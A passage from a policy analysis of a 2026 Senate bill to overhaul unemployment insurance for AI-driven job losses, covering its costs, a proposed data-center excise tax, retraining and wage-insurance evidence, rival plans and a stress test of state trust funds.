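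NASWA, the state agencies' association, wants a different approach, with "targeted investment and flexibility" and support for technology (*2026 Legislative Priorities*, 2026). A steadier formula could pay each state a fixed amount for its systems and core staff, adjusted for inflation, and let only the rest vary with claims. FUTA raises roughly $6 billion a year, at $42 for each of about 150 million workers. Congress could use that money to pay for much of this without a new tax, but it would leave less for loans and Extended Benefits.

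### Who would pay for the 2026 bill

The bill divides its costs between state employers and the federal government. The table is based on a summary from Senator Bennet's office of the 2025 bill, so some terms may differ in the new draft.

| Provision | Who pays |
| --- | --- |
| 26 weeks of benefits, 75 percent formula, higher maximums, paid first week, wider eligibility | State trust funds, through employer taxes |
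| Extended Benefits | Federal government, which now pays half |
| Full wage replacement in emergencies | Federal government |
| Dependents' allowance | Disputed: federal in the summary, apparently state in the bill's text |
| Jobseeker Allowance | Federal government |

There appears to be no official estimate of the plan's total cost. Neither Bennet's office nor the Senate Finance Committee gives one in its description of the plan. The Congressional Budget Office has to publish an estimate once a full committee approves a bill, but no full committee has approved any of Wyden's versions. An official estimate would have to include the benefits that states pay, because the federal budget counts state unemployment taxes as revenue and the benefits as spending.

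The permanent state standards would probably cost employers many billions of dollars a year. In a state that replaces half of wages, the new formula alone would raise benefits by 50% for anyone below the maximum. If the average payment nationwide rose by that much, the current $38 billion in benefits would grow by $19 billion, or about $125 per covered worker. This rough estimate leaves out newly eligible claimants, extra weeks of benefits and any increase in how long people stay unemployed. Benefits would rise much less in states such as Oregon.

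Higher maximum benefits would strain the finances of states with low tax bases most. If California's average wage is about $1,750 a week, its maximum benefit would have to rise from $450 to about $1,170. A worker who received that for 26 weeks would get more than $30,000, as much as the state can now collect in a year on 70 workers at its highest tax rate. California would have to raise its tax base, its rates or both while it still owes billions in pandemic debt.

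Higher benefits would also drain existing reserves faster. A fund that can pay for twelve months of recession-level benefits today could pay for only eight if benefits rose by half. The Labor Department's measure would not reflect this at first because it relies on past costs, so a state could appear to meet the minimum and still run out early in the next recession.

Employers and states can fairly object that Congress would set generous standards and make them pay for the benefits. Full federal funding of Extended Benefits would offset some of that expense in downturns, but it would save states nothing in ordinary years. No state has paid those benefits since April 2022. Supporters have a better answer, which is that a national minimum reduces the advantage a state gets from stingy benefits. That advantage is hard for any legislature to give up alone.

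The bill would also bar states from limiting benefits to fewer than 26 weeks, as many did to balance their funds after the Great Recession, so they would have to raise taxes or borrow instead. This would protect workers, but without a higher taxable wage base, it would make large federal loans more likely. Congress could phase in the benefit floors alongside a higher FUTA wage base, which would give states the revenue to meet them and keep neighboring states from undercutting each other on taxes.

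The federal share is harder to predict because much of it would be spent during recessions. For Extended Benefits, the nearest guide is the $85.3 billion the government spent on additional weeks of benefits in 2020 and 2021. At $42 per worker, FUTA would take more than thirteen years to raise that much, even if all the revenue went to Extended Benefits. Most of the money would therefore have to come from general taxes or borrowing.

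### The data center tax package

Wyden's separate tax proposal would raise federal revenue by removing some tax breaks for data centers and taxing the companies that operate them. Data centers are buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), an August white paper, sets out the design.

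Bonus depreciation is probably the most valuable of the tax breaks. It lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in its first year of use instead of over several years. The white paper would deny it to new data centers. It would also bar investors from using Opportunity Zones, a tax break for investment in low-income areas, and end favorable treatment of the rent that data centers pay to real estate investment trusts. The committee's October release adds research and development credits to the list of breaks to remove.

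#### How the excise tax would work

The tax would apply to a data center's gross receipts (its sales before costs). The staff propose a "low single-digit rate" but give no exact figure. The operator would owe the tax, whether or not it owned the building. Small local operators would be exempt unless they sold services to one of the giant cloud companies. Small in-house computer rooms would also be exempt if the business didn't sell AI or cloud services.

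The tax would be lower for data centers with older equipment. If a fifth of a data center's assets, measured by original cost, were in use before 2024, the tax would fall by a fifth. The largest companies would not get this reduction.

A gross receipts tax would miss the computing a company does for itself, such as running its own chatbot in its own data center, because the company doesn't sell that computing to anyone. For the biggest operators and customers, the white paper would estimate minimum receipts from costs. Suppose a data center costs $900 million a year to run, including a share of the cost of its buildings and equipment, and the rules add a 10 percent profit margin. Its minimum receipts would be $990 million. Even if it sold only $400 million of services to outside customers, it would owe tax on $990 million, which at 2 percent is $19.8 million.

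The minimum would apply to operators with, for example, more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to data centers that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data center services. The staff also plan for data centers in space. If the operator of one claimed to be outside the country, its American customers would withhold the tax from their payments.

#### How much it might raise

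Neither the white paper nor the October release estimates the revenue. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* says that the plan "could raise billions," which is plausible but vague. A million Jobseeker Allowances would cost $13 billion a year. A 2 percent tax would need $650 billion of taxable receipts a year to raise that amount.

A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, which would deny bonus depreciation to businesses that control AI data centers, gives some idea of what the lost tax breaks are worth. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year. Companies could still deduct the cost of their equipment over time, so much of the revenue would come from collecting tax earlier.

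These sums could pay for a moderately sized retraining program, but they would not cover Extended Benefits in a deep recession. The state trust funds would receive none of the money unless Congress shared it with them.

#### Whether the money would go to workers

The committee's release says the excise tax is meant "to fund worker assistance." The white paper invited comments on how to use the revenue, though it said Wyden thought helping people harmed by AI should be a priority. Neither document describes a dedicated fund or a formula that would send the money to unemployment benefits. The tax and the benefits are in separate drafts, so Congress could pass either without the other.

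Among other Democrats' proposals, Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Representative Salinas' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) would tax the electricity that data centers use and assign a fifth of the revenue to a federal conservation fund and another part to affordable housing.

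A dedicated fund would make it harder for Congress to spend the money on something else, but it could also make workers' benefits depend on one industry. If an AI slump caused the next recession, revenue from the data center tax would fall just as claims rose. General revenue also falls in recessions, but the Treasury can borrow to keep paying benefits. Congress could get most of the advantages of both by crediting the tax to a fund and letting the fund draw on the Treasury when it ran short.

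#### Arguments over the tax

Tax experts often stress neutrality, meaning that the tax code shouldn't favor or penalize one kind of investment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. Lautz and colleagues add that the proposals would make the code much more complicated. A tax on receipts also applies to companies that are losing money, and customers may end up paying for taxes charged on computing at several stages before it reaches them. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Roundtable Weekly* objects that the plan would effectively keep investors from using real estate trusts to invest in new data centers.

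The white paper's response is that the industry will keep building without special incentives, since the largest companies were set to spend about $700 billion on data centers in 2026. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supports removing the tax breaks. Lautz and colleagues, who are among the critics, estimate that Warner's bill would reduce the long-run size of the economy by less than 0.05 percent, which suggests that this part would do little damage. That estimate doesn't cover Wyden's tax on receipts, whose effect would depend heavily on the rate.

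Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that lawmakers are choosing among taxes before deciding what a tax should achieve. Wyden's plan has this problem. A tax meant to pay for the strain on power grids and water supplies should depend on how much of them a data center uses, while one meant to discourage layoffs should fall on the employers who make them. A tax on computing receipts serves neither purpose very precisely, because a data center that streams films could owe as much as one that runs software to replace accountants.

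It has one advantage over the payroll taxes that now fund unemployment insurance. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*), so widespread job losses would shrink revenue while raising the need for benefits. State unemployment taxes are even more exposed because they fall only on payrolls. Ramzanali also lists a layoff tax and a surcharge on employers that displace workers. Either would work more like experience rating and could recover some of the cost a company now avoids when it permanently cuts half its staff.

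## Support for displaced workers who retrain

Unemployment insurance suits people who will find a similar job within months. That described most of the unemployed in the spring of 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 23 million unemployed people that April, of whom 18 million were on temporary layoff. These workers expected their old employers to call them back, so they needed income until then rather than a new occupation.

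A worker whose occupation is shrinking may need a year or more to retrain, and the next job often pays less. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania wage records to follow people who had lost long-held jobs at struggling companies. Six years later, they still earned about 25 percent less than if they had kept those jobs. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimates that men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the long run if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

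Unemployment insurance does not make up for lower pay in a worker's next job. An insurance clerk who earned $1,000 a week and takes a job at $750 earns $13,000 less a year, but her benefits end when she starts work. Monroe (2026) also notes in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that many eligible people never apply, and that benefits replace only part of lost wages and last for a limited time.

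Federal law already bars states from denying benefits to people because they are in training approved by the state agency. But only a few states, such as California and Washington, give people in training extra weeks of benefits. Elsewhere, someone who starts a one-year course right after a layoff will normally run out of benefits halfway through.

### Transition Wages and the scholarship pilot

Title III of the 2026 bill would pay displaced workers Transition Wages while they retrain. Its scholarship pilot would help pay tuition for people in job-training programs.

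Accounts of the bill differ on who would qualify. The Senate Finance Committee describes Transition Wages as help for workers "displaced by AI disruption," while Blake describes it as help for people displaced by technological change. Only Blake's wording would clearly cover a warehouse worker who loses a job to a conventional robot. Neither account specifies the weekly payment, the eligible types of training or who would certify that technology caused the layoff.

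It is also unclear how long the payments would last. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support, but cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years. Both could be right, because a worker could receive 26 weeks of regular benefits, 52 weeks of Extended Benefits when unemployment is very high, and 26 weeks of Transition Wages, for a total of 104 weeks.

If that is where the two years come from, someone who lost a job when unemployment was low would get only one year of support, which is enough for many certificates but not for a two-year nursing degree. The program would also be least generous when AI eliminates one occupation while the rest of the economy does well.

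The cost would depend mostly on how many people qualified. At the current average benefit of about $475 a week, 26 extra weeks would cost about $12,350 per person, not including tuition. That comes to about $1.2 billion for 100,000 people and about $12.4 billion for a million.

### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

Congress created a similar program, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), in 1962 for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. The first version required proof that imports had risen mainly because of tariff cuts and that those imports were the major cause of the layoffs. The government did not approve any group of workers until 1969.

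Congress loosened the test in 1974, requiring only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The law defined this as a cause that was "important but not necessarily more important than any other cause." Later changes extended coverage to workers at companies that moved production abroad and at some of those companies' suppliers.

Three or more workers, their union, their employer or a state agency could file a petition. Labor Department investigators then collected the company's sales and production figures, checked import data and asked the company's customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. They were supposed to decide within 40 days. A single approval covered everyone laid off from the affected part of the company during a set period, so individual workers did not have to prove why they had lost their jobs.

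Workers in approved groups could receive paid training, counseling, and help with the costs of job searches and moving. Once their unemployment benefits ran out, those in training could receive weekly payments of the same amount. Under the last full version of the program, income support could last 130 weeks, including regular benefits, which is half a year more than the longest duration reported for Transition Wages.

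The program stopped taking new groups of workers on July 1, 2022, because its legal authority expired. Workers in groups that already had approval could continue. Republicans wanted to renew the program together with the president's fast-track power to negotiate trade deals, which the Biden administration did not seek. The House included a renewal in a competition bill in early 2022, but the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act, left it out.

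The program's closure is therefore weak evidence of whether it worked, but it does show the risk of giving aid an expiry date. *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman, 2026) reports that retraining and other aid for workers displaced in an earlier era has not caught up with the current threat.

### Whether retraining paid off

The two main evaluations of TAA reached opposite conclusions. The official one, summarized by Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2012), compared participants with similar unemployment claimants who were not eligible for the program and followed both groups for four years. Participants worked much less in the first two years, when many were in training. In the fourth year they still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. The evaluation estimated the net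 cost to society at about $54,000 per participant, mostly because of lost earnings.

Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compares similar workers whose petitions were approved or denied partly because of which Labor Department investigator reviewed them. Some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and which one a group got was largely a matter of chance. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than denied workers. The gain came from both higher pay and more time in work. By the tenth year, though, approved workers no longer earned more per year.

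Hyman's comparison is more convincing because people whose employers lost business to imports may have faced worse prospects than other claimants in ways the official study couldn't measure. Many participants in that study also finished training during the Great Recession, and four years may have been too short to see the benefits. But Hyman's estimate applies best to borderline petitions, and it covers the effect of the whole package of aid, not just the courses.

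If the earnings gains from retraining fade within a decade for workers displaced by imports, they could fade sooner for workers who retrain on Transition Wages, because AI keeps improving and could make their new skills less valuable.

Evidence from other programs suggests that the type of training matters a great deal:

- In a large federal experiment, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), researchers randomly offered some people at 28 local workforce agencies money for training. Two and a half years later, those people earned no more than others who had been offered only staff help. Many in the second group had found training elsewhere, which makes the result harder to interpret.
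- Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied displaced workers at community colleges in Washington State in *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005). A year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. Technical, math and science courses accounted for most of the gain, while other courses did little.
- Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of programs that train people for jobs in a particular industry in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). Earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent. These programs screened applicants carefully and served low-wage workers, so the results may not carry over to a laid-off accountant.

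A scholarship that pays for any approved course could therefore waste much of its money. A new federal program shows how hard it is to be selective. Since July 2026, students have been able to use Pell Grants, the main federal aid for low-income students, for short job-training programs. Nadworny (2026) reported in *Federal money for workforce training begins, but few programs qualify* that only 12 states had set out how colleges could apply by the time the program opened. Manno (2026) writes in *Workforce Pell’s Missing Rudder* that states still have to build the systems to identify which programs work.

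Choosing a course also means guessing which jobs will last. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) would have the Labor Department publish short- and medium-term employment forecasts for each occupation, with ranges that reflect uncertainty about AI. Wide ranges would convey that uncertainty accurately but would not be much help to someone deciding whether to spend a year training as a paralegal.

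### Wage insurance

TAA also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job, if the new job paid less than $50,000 a year. It covered half of the lost wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone who had earned $1,200 a week and found a job at $800 would get $200 a week and reach the limit after 50 weeks.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive used the age limit to test the program, comparing people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the next two years, and total earnings over four years by about $18,000, or 26 percent. The researchers concluded that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits, mainly because people went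 back to work sooner.

An older Canadian experiment was less encouraging. In the mid-1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project randomly offered some displaced workers 75 percent of their lost wages, up to C$250 a week, if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer increased full-time work only slightly. The American results come from people around 50 who had lost their jobs to trade, so they don't show how a 30-year-old programmer would respond.

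Wage insurance has better evidence behind it than most retraining, and it doesn't require the government to predict which skills will be valuable. But it pays nothing to people who can't find a job, so it would work best alongside Transition Wages. Wage insurance does not appear in any of the 2026 bill's section headings.

### Why AI is harder to blame than imports

Investigators of trade layoffs could count goods crossing the border and ask customers where they now bought their supplies, but they still had trouble with software. For years the Labor Department turned down many programmers whose work had moved abroad because it did not consider code sent electronically an "article." It changed its policy in 2006 after losing in court.

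Job losses from AI leave fewer records that outsiders can check. Suppose a company with 100 customer service agents starts using a chatbot, loses a large client and cuts 30 jobs in the same quarter. Its managers may not know how many of those jobs the chatbot eliminated. If the company instead stops replacing people who leave, there is no layoff to investigate.

Workers can also lose their jobs because of another company's use of AI. A translation agency, for example, might close because its clients now use AI instead. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) handled a similar problem by surveying customers, but a translation agency may have hundreds of small clients who have no reason to answer.

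Many jobs will change gradually. Experts told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that AI may affect workers more by changing their tasks than by causing mass unemployment, according to Senator Jim Banks (2026), the Indiana Republican who chaired the hearing. Banks said existing labor statistics often don't show how the tasks in an occupation are changing.

Banks and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, want employers to supply some of the missing information through the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. Federal law already requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, employers would have to state in these notices when AI was a substantial factor and estimate the percentage of jobs lost to it. The bill would also commission a study of how to design a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program.

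Layoff notices that ask employers about AI would be useful for research but unreliable as a basis for benefits. Some executives credit AI for job cuts to make the company look efficient to investors, while others avoid mentioning it because it angers staff and customers. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first months no employer answered yes.

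Linking benefits to an employer's answer about AI's role in a layoff would add another bias. If the federal government paid for Transition Wages, an employer could help its former workers at no cost by blaming AI. An employer would have reason to deny AI's role if its own taxes rose with each case.

A loose test like the one for imports would reduce disputes, because AI would only have to be one important cause of a layoff. But as more companies adopt AI, almost any office layoff could pass. The test would then exclude few people but still delay everyone's payments while investigators collected evidence.

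### Rival plans

Other plans published in 2026 rely less on proving the cause of each layoff. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies and put the money into an AI Horizon Fund. Supporters say the fund would pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "through no fault of their own," which is the ordinary test for unemployment insurance.

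Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set up a national board to support training as employers adopt AI. According to PolicyRisk's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would give priority for services, including individual training accounts, to dislocated workers, recent graduates and people whose wages have fallen. Participants would pay part of the cost of their training. Including graduates is sensible because a graduate who has never been hired has no layoff to certify.

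*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by Robert Litan, proposes insurance against AI-driven disruption in the job market. Litan has supported wage insurance for a quarter of a century. In 2001 he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed paying displaced workers half of their lost wages, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after a layoff. Workers who had held a full-time job for two years would have qualified, whether they lost it because of imports, technology or something else. Litan and Kletzer expected the plan to cost a few billion dollars a year.

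| Plan | Cause test | Main payment | Cost or funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transition Wages | Displacement by AI or other technology | Weekly income during retraining | No published estimate; separate tax on data centers |
| Kelly's bill | Job loss through no fault of the worker, for the safety net | Training, paid work and income support | Tax on large technology companies |
| Warner's bill | Priority groups, including dislocated workers | Training accounts | Five years of funding, tied to temporary tax changes for AI data centers |
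| Litan and Kletzer's 2001 plan | None beyond displacement from a long-held job | Half of lost wages in a new job | A few billion dollars a year |

Lautz and colleagues estimated that limits on bonus depreciation would raise about $3 billion a year. If those limits are the tax changes behind Warner's funding, each year's revenue would pay 26 weeks of average benefits to about 240,000 people, with nothing left for training.

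Two other bills would create jobs instead of retraining people. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced one in August to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, to fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen's bill would offer paid jobs to the long-term unemployed, according to Brown. An agency can check how long someone has been out of work much more easily than why their job disappeared.

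### Helping job losers whatever the cause

The Economic Policy Institute wants policymakers to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason." Two clerks with the same experience, savings and job prospects need the same help, even if one lost her job to software and the other to a merger. If aid depends on the cause of the job loss, the clerks are treated differently, and the first waits longer for payment because someone has to investigate.

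There is a case for giving special aid to people who lose their jobs for particular reasons. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) rested partly on the idea that the government owed something to people harmed by its decision to lower tariffs, and the program also helped win votes for trade deals. The government has not made a similar decision to replace clerks with software, although it subsidizes data centers through the tax code. An AI program might still attract more political support than general aid, particularly if AI companies paid for it.

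Cost is the more serious objection to dropping the test. Near its end, TAA covered around 100,000 newly eligible workers a year, while American employers lay off or fire roughly 20 million people a year. Most of those people find work without retraining, and paying them all to train would waste money and keep many out of jobs they could have taken.

Congress could limit the cost by basing support on a worker's job prospects instead of the cause of the layoff. The main federal job-training law already defines most dislocated workers as people who have lost a job, qualify for unemployment benefits or have used them up, and are unlikely to return to their previous industry or occupation. Since 1993, federal law has also required states to identify claimants who are likely to run out of benefits, and many states use statistical models to do this. These models make mistakes and may be slow to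 reflect the decline of a once-secure occupation. But states can check the predictions against what happened to earlier claimants, while nobody can observe how many jobs a company would have kept without AI.

This approach would also be easier to expand as AI's effects become clearer. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting could misdirect money and that preparing too little could leave workers without support. It recommends policies that Congress can scale to match AI's actual effects. Wyden could keep Transition Wages but open them to anyone unlikely to return to their old occupation, and add wage insurance for people who find lower-paid work. If few people lost their jobs to AI, the programs would still help workers displaced by imports, robots or a declining industry.

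## Whether the system could absorb mass AI layoffs

Unemployment insurance is under little strain in late 2026. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, with 6.9 million people out of work, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures republished in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Evermore puts new claims in 2026 at about 211,000 a week, the same as just before the pandemic. If AI causes mass layoffs, the strain on the system will depend on how many people lose their jobs and how fast, and even more on whether they can find new ones.

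### Jobs and claims in late 2026

Other November figures were weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 off the September and October totals, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists found the report confusing because unemployment fell in the same month, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). The jobs figure comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment figure from a survey of households, and either can be misleading for a month or two.

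CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation, so AI isn't needed to explain it.

Nobody has a reliable count of layoffs caused by AI. Blake reports that no major displacement had occurred by late October and that most job cuts linked to AI were in technology. Monroe notes that employers blame AI for layoffs whether or not the evidence supports the claim. Some members of Congress want better data. One House bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the jobs AI has created, eliminated or changed, and another would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, according to Fortune (2026).

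In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US reported that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

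The size of that gap depends on the trend line. Many companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would produce a similar pattern without any AI. Other coverage has been more optimistic. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page lists a September article in The Economist headlined "The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here," and one in The Wall Street Journal about an unusually good job market for Americans without college degrees.

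Still, 1.5 million jobs is nearly 1 percent of the labor force, and their loss has hardly affected unemployment insurance claims. Some of the people who would have held those jobs probably took other work, stayed in school or stopped looking. Someone who has never been hired can't be laid off, so this kind of decline can become large before weekly claims rise.

### How soon AI might replace most workers

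Forecasts of AI progress differ by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

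The first two forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how many people employers will lay off. A company has to buy the software, reorganize the work around it and decide who is responsible for mistakes, so some employers will move slowly even if the technology is ready. The short forecasts still matter for policy because the bill's main standards would not bind states until January 2028, and a state that started replacing its claims system today might not finish before 2030.

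AI could also change tasks more than it eliminates jobs, as experts told Senator Banks' subcommittee in July. In that case, most people would stay with their employer but do different work, perhaps for fewer hours. Ordinary unemployment insurance would help few of them. Short-time compensation, which pays partial benefits to workers whose hours are cut, would be more useful. The 2025 bill would require every state to offer it and would cover workers who lose up to 80 percent of their hours, according to Senator Bennet's office.

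### A stress test

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a rise in unemployment would cost the state trust funds:

added cost = added unemployed people × share receiving benefits × average weekly benefit × weeks paid

The test below applies it to three cases. In the first, unemployment rises from 4 to 5 percent over two years. In the second, it rises from 4 to 7 percent within one year. In the third, it jumps from 4 to 15 percent in two months, about as much as in spring 2020, and stays there. Companies usually take much longer than two months to adopt new software, so the third case is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

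#### Assumptions

The November figures imply a labor force of about 172 million, so each percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. The test holds the labor force constant.

An estimated 22 percent of the unemployed currently receive regular benefits. These benefits cost about $38 billion a year, enough to pay about 1.5 million people at a time $475 a week each. The test uses the 22 percent share for the slow rise, in which many of the added unemployed would be people who had not been hired. It uses 40 percent for the three-point rise, close to the share that regular benefits reached in 2009, because layoffs add people with recent wages. It uses 60 percent for the sudden jump because most of the newly unemployed would have just lost jobs.

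In the first two cases, the cost covers a full year after unemployment reaches its new level. As some people stopped claiming benefits, others would start, so the test counts 52 weeks. In the third case, almost everyone would lose their job at once and few would find another, so the test counts the weeks until regular benefits run out. It assumes an average of 23 weeks now, because some states offer fewer than 26 and some claimants qualify for fewer.

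The test assumes that the bill would raise the average benefit by 50 percent, to $712, and that its wider eligibility would raise each share by 8 to 10 percentage points. A 50 percent increase is probably an overestimate for states with generous formulas. The test leaves out the Jobseeker Allowance and Extended Benefits at this stage and assumes that Congress passes no emergency law.

| Rise in unemployment | Rules | People added | Share paid | Weekly benefit | Weeks | Added cost |
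| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point, slow | Current | 1.7 million | 22% | $475 | 52 | $9 billion |
| 1 point, slow | Bill | 1.7 million | 30% | $712 | 52 | $19 billion |
| 3 points in a year | Current | 5.2 million | 40% | $475 | 52 | $51 billion |
| 3 points in a year | Bill | 5.2 million | 50% | $712 | 52 | $96 billion |
| 11 points, lasting | Current | 19 million | 60% | $475 | 23 | $125 billion |
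| 11 points, lasting | Bill | 19 million | 70% | $712 | 26 | $246 billion |

The shares of the added unemployed who receive benefits are the weakest part of the calculation. If the share in the second case were 30 percent instead of 40 percent, the cost under current rules would be $38 billion instead of $51 billion.

#### How long the trust funds would last

The Labor Department projects that the net national balance will grow from $64.9 billion in September 2026 to $132.4 billion five years later. That implies a surplus of about $13.5 billion a year and yearly revenue of roughly $51.5 billion. The next table shows how long the balance would last if revenue stayed at that level. The bill would also raise the cost of benefits for people who are already unemployed by about $19 billion a year, which alone would turn the surplus into a deficit.

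| Rise in unemployment | Current rules | Bill, with no tax increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point, slow | Balance keeps growing, but slowly | About three and a half years |
| 3 points in a year | Almost two and a half years | A little over a year |
| 11 points, lasting | About three months | Less than two months |

These times are too optimistic for many states, since one state can't spend another's reserves. Thirty-five of the 53 jurisdictions started 2026 with less than the recommended minimum in reserve, and California, already in debt, would have to borrow much sooner than the national figures suggest. But employers' experience-rated taxes would start to rise after a year or two, which would slow the decline in reserves. States can also borrow to keep paying benefits, so for claimants, running out of reserves is the least urgent of the possible failures.

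### What would fail first in each case

#### A slow rise of one point

An extra 1.7 million unemployed people over two years is about 16,000 a week. Even if they all filed, weekly claims would rise by only 8 percent. State agencies could process the extra claims, and the trust funds could pay the benefits.

The system would fail first on eligibility. Under the test's assumptions, 78 percent of the additional unemployed people would receive no benefits in an average week. Some would have quit their jobs, used up their benefits or never applied, and others would never have had a job.

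The bill would help many of them through the Jobseeker Allowance, but it would not give them extra weeks of benefits, because an unemployment rate of 5 percent is below the 5.5 percent trigger. The 2025 bill's rapid-rise trigger would stay off too. It requires a half-point increase between the first and last three-month averages of the past year, and a rate rising half a point a year would increase by about 0.4 points between them. If the same rise took one year instead of two, the trigger would switch on.

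#### A rise of three points in a year

Unemployment would rise by about 100,000 people a week. Claims would rise by more than that, because some people would find work while others lost it. But even 300,000 extra claims a week would bring the weekly total to only about 511,000, less than a tenth of the 2020 peak. Payments would probably slow, as they did in the Great Recession, but not collapse everywhere. States that already pay late would have the most trouble.

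The weakest point under current law is how long benefits last. People laid off in the first month would run out of benefits after about three months in a 12-week state and six months in most others. Extended Benefits would not begin until the eleventh month, when the three-month average unemployment rate reached 6.5 percent, and only states with the optional trigger would pay them. The insured unemployment rate would be about 2.4 percent, less than half the level required for the trigger that every state must use.

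The bill would make the most difference in this case. Every state would pay 26 weeks of benefits, and the rapid-rise trigger would switch on in about the fourth month. Once average unemployment passed 6.5 percent, workers would get 26 more weeks, for a total of a year. At $712 a week per person, each million people on Extended Benefits would cost the federal government about $37 billion a year.

Under the bill, state finances would be the first part of the system to fail. Many state unemployment funds would run out within a year unless the states had already raised taxes, and employers would then face higher tax rates while the economy was weak.

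#### A jump of eleven points that lasts

Timely payment would fail first under either set of rules. If 15 million people filed within eight weeks, agencies would receive almost 1.9 million additional claims a week. If 30% of those claims needed manual review and agencies doubled the number of reviews they normally complete, they would still have about four million undecided claims after eight weeks and would need more than a year to clear them. Regular benefits last at most half a year in most states, so many claimants would get a decision only after their benefit period had ended.

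The trust funds would run out next, within about three months under current law. Extended Benefits would start in every state because the insured unemployment rate would rise to between 8 and 9 percent. The states' half of the cost would add roughly $30 billion.

After six months, almost everyone would have used up their regular benefits, so the insured rate, which the required trigger depends on, would drop sharply. In states without the optional trigger, Extended Benefits could then shut down with unemployment still at 15 percent. Even if they continued, a worker's benefits would typically run out after nine months in a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits, and after about four months in a state with 12.

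The 2025 bill would prevent that shutdown and allow up to 78 weeks of benefits in all. If none of the 13.3 million recipients found work, 52 weeks of Extended Benefits would cost the federal government about $490 billion, more than half of what all the unemployment programs paid during the pandemic.

The speed of job losses and their permanence cause different failures. If the same 19 million people lost their jobs over two years, an average of about 180,000 would become unemployed each week, and agencies might manage fairly well. Workers would still run out of benefits, though not all at the same time.

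### How AI layoffs would differ from pandemic layoffs

#### Jobs that don't come back

Most people laid off in April 2020 were waiting for their old employers to call them back. Workers whose jobs have been replaced by AI will not be called back, and they will be competing for the same openings as laid-off colleagues with similar skills. Monroe gives the example of logistics workers who lose their jobs in several industries at once and take longer to find new ones because of the competition.

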